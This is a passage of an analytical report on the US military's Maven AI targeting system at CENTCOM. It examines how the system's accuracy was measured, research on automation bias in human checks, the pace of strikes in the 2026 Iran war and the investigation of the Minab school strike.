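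Whitworth's figures for Maven measured speed and volume. The delay in running its models had fallen by 80 percent in a year, and the agency was getting millions of detections a day. He said that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but then proposed measuring the year's progress by how quickly the models reached a conclusion. A model can become five times as fast without becoming more accurate. At a million detections a day, even 99 percent precision would mean 10,000 false detections daily, although many detections will be of ships and vehicles that nobody intends to strike.

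Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited two AI models, including one that Maven used, under its new standards, but he did not give their scores. The Department of War's Office of Inspector General (also called DoD OIG) has evaluated Maven, but its report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (10 February 2026), is classified. The report's one recommendation is also classified, and the office lists it as open.

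Manson's 2026 interviews suggest that accuracy remained a problem in at least one area, identifying ships. The military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the boats carrying the software have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Identifying and tracking ships from a boat is harder than marking launchers in satellite images for an analyst to check, so these problems are weak evidence about CENTCOM's results.

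Information about errors in combat is even scarcer. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, but so much of the record is secret that this doesn't prove it failed to do so. Shabibi also describes a strike that shows how little one can infer about the result from a detection score.

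During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The model had correctly found a vehicle, so the detection would count as a success in measures of both recall and precision.

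CENTCOM may not be able to calculate its error rate for the strikes Moore discussed. In an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, The Independent identified a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as a civilian killed in the February 2024 strikes in Iraq. Moore had said computer vision helped find the targets, but CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Unless the command records which strikes began with a detection, it cannot count how many of those detections were wrong.

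## What lessons did Moore draw, and have they held up?

Moore expected AI tools to make mistakes, and most of her advice was about catching them in time. She wanted CENTCOM to test software early, with its real users in realistic conditions, and to repeat the test every 90 days. She also wanted each new tool to run beside the old process until its users accepted it. She thought AI should be used where people could easily detect its errors, and that they should treat its output as "first triage" and check it at every step. She never published these lessons as a list, but she returned to them in articles, interviews and panels from 2023 to 2024.

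### How Digital Falcon Oasis worked

Moore criticized the common safety practice of keeping users away from software until developers have fixed the known problems. "You actually introduce more risk by removing the user," she told an Intel conference, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom aims to be Pentagon’s AI ‘integration testbed’*. She reasoned that engineers working alone may build an advanced model without knowing how people will use it, or what network capacity and data those people will have.

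CENTCOM's exercise series put users and engineers in the same room. The June 2023 round aimed for more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Moore said each morning's briefing included an "engineering update", in which developers and staff went through the tools they would use that day and chose what to fix in the coming week. The staff then ran the exercise, which included a bomber dropping live munitions. After each briefing to senior officials, the director of operations would announce that it was time to "break the fourth wall", and everyone stopped to discuss where the software had fallen short while the developers took notes. Revised versions often appeared within hours. Sometimes the group found that the problem was a policy or procedure, which new code would not fix.

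A later round, which Moore and Cogbill described in Defense One that October, had the same goal. Teams presented their results on a live map instead of slides, and an analyst could open the video from an unmanned aircraft over the Gulf in three clicks. The two articles are positive about the tools, but neither includes the number of targets the staff processed or the share they got wrong.

Repetition mattered because users and engineers did not understand each other at first. Moore told the CSIS audience that they had looked at each other as if they spoke different languages. After several rounds, the users knew that their job was to find where a tool broke. Moore had started with targeting because it had a fixed workflow and a known set of users. Logistics and planning followed, and by September 2024 almost every directorate was taking part. Some ran their own exercises because every 90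 days was too slow.

Moore said she was delighted when someone called a program the worst software tool they had ever used, since the alternative was to hear it five years later, after CENTCOM had overinvested. The recommendation engine is good evidence for the value of finding failures early, because CENTCOM learned in an exercise that the engine did worse than its own planners, which was much less harmful than learning it in a strike.

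Running a tool beside the old process is a stricter test than an exercise, because the problems are real. Alex Miller, the Army chief of staff's technology officer, pointed out on the same panel that the new software faced the same conditions as the operation without necessarily being connected to the strikes. Running both also produces two answers to the same problem, so when they differ, staff can find out which was wrong and count the errors each made. CENTCOM has published no such count. According to Moore, the old process ended when the users said they were ready.

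### What a satisfied user can't report

Moore wanted users to say that a tool had saved them time, improved their safety or helped them carry out their mission. She told the panel that the technologists had done their job if users confirmed any one of these.

That is a reasonable standard for software that replaces emailed PDFs, since the user can see whether the data arrived. It works less well for a model that can be wrong without the user noticing. Suppose a model marks 200 objects, 20 of them wrongly. An analyst who checks each one for a minute needs 200 minutes and finds all 20 errors. Another analyst glances at each for six seconds, finishes in 20 minutes and lets ten errors through. The second analyst can honestly say that the tool saved three hours. (The numbers are invented.)

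Users' opinions do change when they notice errors. Miller told the panel that a user who gets one really bad answer may never trust the system again. But satisfaction can't reflect errors that nobody spots, and it may even rise as people check less.

Moore thought measurement was still necessary even with users' approval. DefenseScoop quotes her as saying that early testing would help the command to speak "in quantitative terms" about responsible use of AI. In public, however, she cited users' relief and gave no figures.

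### Is it obvious when something is off?

The lesson that AI should be used where errors are easy to detect holds only if people detect them. Moore assured Bloomberg News that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

There is a good case for this. The staff who check detections are trained to do so, and they may recognise a lorry that the model has labelled a rocket launcher. They can also compare the image with the other data on their screens. A suspected target must then go through target development, nomination and approval. If three stages each catch 80 percent of the errors that reach them, only 8 of every 1,000 errors get through all three.

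However, that result assumes the stages fail independently. If the second and third stages rely on the same information as the first, they may catch nothing that the first one missed, in which case 200 of the 1,000 errors get through.

Moore's experience is also a poor guide to how often people overlook errors, because she could remember only the ones that somebody had noticed. For example, when a model misses a launcher, no yellow box appears, so an analyst who looks only at the boxes will not see the launcher.

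By September 2024 Moore herself sounded more worried. She told the CSIS audience that staff "must, not should, must" check the output, or they might get into the habit of thinking the software can run without them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most of those ten rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave advice, which was right or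 wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background apparently makes people more willing to defer to AI. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right and people averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

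A follow-up study tested people more like Moore's trained staff. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the image showed enough to answer correctly, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public group in 9.0 percent.

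Those percentages seem low partly because they also count rounds in which the AI was right, judging by the number of trials. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice score. So training may help, as Moore would have expected, though the study can't show that it caused the difference. Even so, the cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in 12, on images they could have checked themselves.

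The cadets also failed to switch to correct advice in about 44 percent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of the machine. The figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. But a human check can add an error as well as remove one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

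Two other points in the paper count against Moore's claim. AI errors now often look plausible, and an earlier review found that people are worse at catching errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for Maven, better models will make fewer errors, but staff will be worse at catching them.

None of this measures how well CENTCOM's staff check targets. The cadets worked alone, without a radar picture, for a tiny amount of course credit. Analysts at a headquarters have a radar picture and colleagues to ask, but they may also have to get through hundreds of detections on a long shift. The experiment also did not test whether people notice what the machine fails to point out.

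In Katrina Manson's book, an officer recalls agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." (quoted in Kraus). According to GZERO Media (2026), he was an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later changed his mind. He could see little about why the machine had flagged each target.

This is one man's recollection, and quick agreement is the right response if the detections are correct. Accepting a detection is also very different from approving a strike. But his account is hard to reconcile with Moore's picture of people who constantly check. If the man could not see why the machine had flagged something, he could judge only whether the result looked plausible, and he would have accepted a plausible error.

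People also have fewer chances to catch a mistake than they used to. Manson told Hendrix that Maven Smart System's developers had counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. The software replaced the human at three and made the human a supervisor at another. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, when Moore was saying that a human checked in at the end of every step involving AI. Both accounts can be true if "checking in" includes supervising, but a supervisor sees less than someone who does the work.

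### One target every 86 seconds

The goal from Moore's 2023 exercises was met in combat on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason for that number. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

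A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Over the 38 days, the average was about one every four minutes. The 86-second figure doesn't show how long anyone had to decide whether each target was legitimate.

Staff review targets in parallel. If five teams work around the clock, each can spend five times 86 seconds on a target, or about seven minutes. With 50 teams, each can spend about 72 minutes. Staff also prepare many targets before a war begins, so they may have spent hours reviewing a building weeks or months before it was struck on the first day. The military has not released the figures needed to work out the real time per target, which are the number of reviewers, the hours they worked and the share of targets they prepared in advance.

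Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no figure either. His concern is more plausible for targets found during the fighting, which staff can't prepare months ahead. GZERO Media, citing Manson, reports that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Unless more reviewers are added or some targets go unreviewed, reviewers will have a fifth as much time for each target.

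The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. That may well be true, and it establishes who is responsible, but it doesn't determine how much a commander can find out before deciding. A commander who approves a target usually relies on a file put together by other people and software, and can only decide well if the file is right.

The 1,000-target goal measured speed. Moore had asked only whether the command could handle that many targets, and a software exercise could not show whether hitting them would achieve anything. O'Connor cites reporting that by July 2026 CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war still went on into the autumn. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

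### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while earlier reports put it above 170.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026. Most of what is known comes from leaks and partial statements. In March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that an early military inquiry blamed a US missile and a "targeting error". According to Klare, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's September reporting.

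The investigation moved slowly. On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said the inquiry had sat with a military command for months. Leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally helps establish what went wrong.

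No published official finding establishes that AI played a part. The press accounts conflict. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but in summarizing the preliminary assessment he also writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was human. O'Connor mentions media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven's general use that day doesn't show how the school came to be on the list or who last reviewed it.

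The outdated record is a problem for Moore's claim whether or not AI was involved. If the databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, an analyst who checked the target against them would have found no discrepancy. Several stages of approval protect no better than one when every stage relies on the same outdated records. Preparing targets in advance makes this failure more likely, because a building's use can change between the review and the strike.

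CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven Smart System, The Yeshiva World reports. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes amount to an admission that the old checks were not enough, but they don't prove that the software caused the error, since a program can help catch mistakes that came from elsewhere. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone has to act on the warning and fix the record.

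Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up the same kind of error. He was less concerned about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Moore's advice mostly leaves out that later check. She wanted people to check every output before a strike and users to say whether the tool had helped them. A targeting officer in Tampa can say the same evening whether the tool helped, but may never learn who was in the building that was hit.
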